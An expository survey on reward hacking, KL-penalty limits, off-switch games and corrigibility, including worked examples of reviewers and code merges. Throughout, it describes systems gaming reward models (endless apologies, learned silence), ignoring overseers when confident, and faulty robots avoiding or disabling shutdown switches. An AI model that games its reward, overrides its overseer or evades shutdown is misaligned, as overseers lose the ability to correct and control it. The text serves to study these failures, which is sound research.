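Even very large reward models badly overrate some answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a system to find such answers. It reliably found poor and unusual answers that got high scores from models such as Nemotron 340B, which is more than a hundred times the size of the largest proxy in the 2022 experiments. Adding these answers to the training data made the reward models more robust.

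Training can find answers that a reward model scores too highly, even when nobody intends it to. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), systems trained against models that score each step of reasoning reached near-perfect scores while their share of correct answers stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from style. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favor apologies. The system trained against it learned to keep apologizing, until the training run collapsed.

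Aouad et al. and Gao et al. both started from pretrained language models, so their results show the effect of size but not how much pretraining contributes. A larger reward model lets a designer optimize further before the answers get worse, but none of these studies found a size that prevents the decline.

### Staying close to an imitator

Many developers limit the damage by penalizing the system's KL divergence from a base model that only predicts human text. This discourages the system from doing things that the base model would rarely do. If the base model gives an action probability $p$, making that action certain produces a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats (natural-log units), or 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million action.

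*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) gives a reason to expect this method to fail as systems improve. If the people whose text the base model imitates would never take a certain action, the penalty for that action should be infinite. But a Bayesian imitator that has seen only some of their behaviour can't rule the action out, so it must give the action some probability, which makes the penalty finite.

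Suppose the code reviewer would never approve a certain back door, but an imitator assigns approval a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, losing only 0.001 nats by hedging. A system that always approves the back door has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the reviewer.

The main theorem shows that if the imitator has a universal prior, the probability left over for bad actions cannot be tiny for simple behaviour in new situations. For any model of the person in the class, there is a second program that behaves the same way until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a few technical details. If those come to 30 bits, it starts with about a billionth of the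 first program's weight. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.

Every model in the class, including the true one, has such a partner, so when the event happens, about a billionth of the imitator's total weight supports maximizing reward. A system can wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward with a total loss of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it continues. That averages about 0.00002 nats per action over a million actions.

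These partner programs resemble the malign hypotheses that imitate well until a chosen moment. They do almost no harm in a plain imitator, which acts on them about one time in a billion. But a reward-seeking learner does harm because it picks out the one option in a billion that gets the most reward.

More human data barely helps. The limit in the theorem depends on how complicated the simplest new event is, and not directly on the amount of data. The paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which constantly encounter new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

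They looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The system played a teacher in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward was a small program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The teacher could diverge from the unmodified model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

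With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, and continuing it used little more. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. The researchers doubt that teachers in real conversations answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence in even one conversation in 22,000, the minimum frequency that a 10-nat limit might seem to require, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

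In longer conversations, silent turns were about as frequent as before with a total divergence of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. The experiment supports only part of their theory, because their theorem relies on reward maximization taking a short program, and that is not why silence is simple.

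One alternative is to keep the system close to a conservative imitator, which never gives an action more probability than the person would, as long as the true model is among the plausible ones. A system within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it cannot take an action that the person would never take. The drawback is that the system must sometimes query the person instead of acting.

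Nobody knows how to compute the conservative imitator for a large language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires the true model of the person to be in the class.

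### Why an uncertain system accepts correction

A different safeguard is for the system to let its overseer stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a system would allow this if its goal is to do what is best for a person but it isn't sure what that is. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

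Suppose a merge is worth 4 points to the reviewer if it's the kind the reviewer wants and −6 if it isn't. Not merging is worth 0. The table shows the value the system expects from merging at once and from asking first.

| System's confidence that the merge is good | How often the reviewer decides wrongly | Merge at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | never | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
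| 70% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| 99% | never | 3.90 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 20% | 3.90 | 3.16 | −0.74 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking never hurts if the person always decides correctly, and strictly helps if the system is also unsure whether the plan is good. The incentive to ask weakens as the system becomes more confident or the person less reliable. In the last row, the system does better by ignoring the reviewer. That can be the right choice. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

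Not asking is the right choice only if the 99% confidence is justified. After twenty patches, the learner whose hypothesis class left out a preference for tidy code was 99.86% confident in a rule that was wrong about one patch in five. A system using that learner would stop asking the reviewer when it most needed to.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives an everyday example, in which a system is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. Asking for chocolate will not persuade it otherwise, since it may decide that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, in which a person and a system share a reward that only the person knows. Yudkowsky and others call the general problem fully updated deference. A system that has learned all it can from a person has no further reason to defer to them.

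The same post changes other assumptions of the game one at a time. If the game has a hundred rounds, a system told to switch off learns that its first proposal was bad, but it stays on because it might find a good one in the 99 rounds left. Letting the person also answer "wait" restores the incentive to switch off when told to. Deference also weakens because people make more mistakes when they judge long plans, and because answering queries takes their time. In most of these cases the system paused or fell back on cautious behaviour instead of carrying out the rejected plan, which the post takes as a sign that deference may fail gracefully.

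*The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves with pointing out another gap. If the system can get the same information some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

### When the right reward is missing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may disobey it. If its model of the person is right, a robot that infers what the person wants and acts on that does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. But the robot that acts on its inferences will never follow an order unless the order is optimal under some reward function in its class.

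In one of their examples, a robot knows about two features and has three actions, which score −1, 0 and +1 on both features. Whatever weights the robot puts on the features, the first or the third action is at least as good as the second. Suppose the second action is to do nothing, and the person orders it because of a danger that neither feature measures. The robot then has no reason to obey, however often the person repeats the order.

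In simulations with ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed more often than it should have, and could end up doing worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still ended up doing as well as possible. A system that decides when to obey is therefore safer with a hypothesis class that is too large than with one that is too small.

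Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm a small error can do. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences, with both cases equally likely. In 10% of robots, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it no matter what the person says. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and the risky action is really worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 points to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is below zero and the person would do better without the robot.

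An off switch doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot does something else. This yields 0.9 points on average, because robots that work score 1 and the others score 0. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will, and the loss comes back. A large reward for stopping makes the robot stop all the time. If the robot earns the same for stopping as for going on, it avoids the switch whenever doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

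Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. Suppose a system is about to release a change, and the reviewer objects for security reasons. The system considers two hypotheses about what the reviewer mainly cares about. If it is speed, the release is worth 2 points, and the reviewer says "stop" by mistake 1% of the time. If it is security, the release is worth −50 points, and the reviewer says "stop" 99% of the time. The system stops once its probability for "security" passes 2/52, or about 3.8%. The table shows that probability after each order to stop, assuming the system treats repeated orders as independent.

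| Prior weight of "security" | After one "stop" | After two | After three | System stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% | at the first order |
| one in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 49% | at the third order |
| zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

As in ordinary prediction, a tiny prior weight on the correct model only causes a delay. But if the release can't be undone, a system that doesn't obey until the third order is no better than one that never obeys.

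Carey concludes that a shutdown button should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of possible actions is wrong. He wants a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, in a system with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specially designed reward functions guarantees that a system accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the system each see only part of the situation. The guarantee holds only for a system that has those rewards, so a sign error could still defeat it.

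### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A system might instead detect that its hypothesis class is wrong and become more obedient. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders and use them as a test. If its class is adequate, a robot that picks the reward under which an order is most likely should nearly always agree with the first order it hears. For each of the ten orders, the robot checks whether the ordered action is best under the reward it would infer from that order alone. If the agreement is well below 100%, it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, this helped the robots that lacked features and did not hurt the others in the end.

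Carey objects that the check depends on other parts of the model being right. Suppose the person always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software can't tell the two apart. The robot sees what looks like the same choice every time, predicts it perfectly, and then takes the bad action.

Bobu and colleagues measure the fit more directly, by estimating how close to random the person looks under every candidate reward. When someone pushes a robot arm, the robot computes the smallest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. If the only feature is distance from the table, a push straight down is efficient, so it was probably meant to change that distance. A mostly sideways push wastes effort, and the more effort a push wastes, the less the robot learns from it.

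In one test, a person kept pushing a robot's arm to hold a cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's orientation. A robot that took every push at face value changed its estimate of how much the person cared about the table, and moved back and forth erratically. The robot that judged the pushes barely changed its estimate and moved smoothly.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when no hypothesis fits a correction, a robot could stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. Dismissing it is reasonable if it was an accidental nudge. But if the correction is an order to stop, dismissing it is the disobedience that Carey describes, so a system that tests whether any hypothesis fits also needs a rule about which orders it must follow without understanding them.

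Querying when hypotheses disagree, as the conservative imitator does, misses a different kind of error, one that the hypotheses share. "Approves correct code" and "approves code that passes the tests" both got three of the reviewer's first twenty patches wrong. They agreed on all three, so a learner that queries only on disagreement would have acted on each without asking. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which training several reward models and scoring answers pessimistically reduced overoptimization, but models trained on the same comparisons can also share an error.

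### Hypotheses that leave questions open

These remedies all start from a class of complete models and look for signs that the class has failed. Kosoy proposed a more basic change, infra-Bayesian learning, and developed it with Alexander Appel from 2020. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, and the learner does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. It rates a plan by its expected value under the member that makes that value lowest. With several hypotheses, it averages these worst cases, weighted by its prior.

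This allows hypotheses that describe the overseer only in part. For example, a hypothesis could be that the reviewer approves at least 95% of short, tidy patches, with no claim about long ones. The real reviewer fits this hypothesis even if their judgment of long patches is too complicated for any program in the learner's class. Suppose merging a patch the reviewer would approve earns 1 point, merging one they would reject loses 5, and making a query loses 0.5.

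| Patch | Lowest chance of approval that the hypothesis allows | Worst case if merged | Worst case if the learner asks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and tidy | 95% | +0.70 | +0.45 | merge |
| Long | 0% | −5.00 | −0.50 | ask |

A learner with one complete but wrong model of the reviewer would assign a definite probability to the reviewer approving the long patch, and might merge it. The infra-Bayesian learner asks the reviewer because its hypothesis doesn't specify that probability.

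The theory replaces the assumption that the true model is in the class with the weaker assumption that some set in the class contains it. Under suitable conditions, such as the learner being able to recover from its mistakes, the learner eventually does about as well as the best plan for the worst member of that set. This guarantee is weak if the set is very broad. A hypothesis that allows the reviewer to do anything contains the truth, but a learner with only that hypothesis asks about every patch forever. The designer still has to find statements about the overseer that are both true and specific enough to act on.

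The example also takes the values of 1, −5 and −0.5 as given. If the learner has to infer how much a bad merge harms the reviewer, it again faces the problem of identifying what the reviewer wants, because leaving part of the reviewer's behaviour unspecified doesn't help separate mistakes from preferences. The guarantees are for idealized learners that can compute the worst case over large sets of models, which nobody can do for a neural network of the size in use today.
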